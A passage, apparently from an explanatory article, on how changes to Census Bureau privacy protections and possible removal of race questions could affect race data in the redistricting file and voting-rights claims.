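Data on race are most at risk in the redistricting file. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau last published this file without noise in 1980. That version had less detail on race, no voting-age population, and block-level figures only in some areas. Courts and mapmakers use voting-age population by race to judge whether a minority group can elect its preferred candidates, so returning to the 1980 format would make some voting-rights claims harder to prove. Abowd told NPR that he expected most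 political mapmakers to find the coarsened data unusable.

The government may also collect less data on race. Leaked plans for 2030 cite the order as a reason to remove questions on race and ethnicity from the main census form, according to Jarosz and colleagues. In October, Hardy (2026) wrote in *Counted* that the White House budget office was reviewing a separate proposal to roll back the standards for collecting these data. If the Bureau stops asking about race, nobody can use its tables to check whether a school-funding formula or a voting map treats racial groups equally.

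So far, these are mostly forecasts. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, along with a simulated unprotected file, so outside researchers can measure how much accuracy and detail each group would lose.
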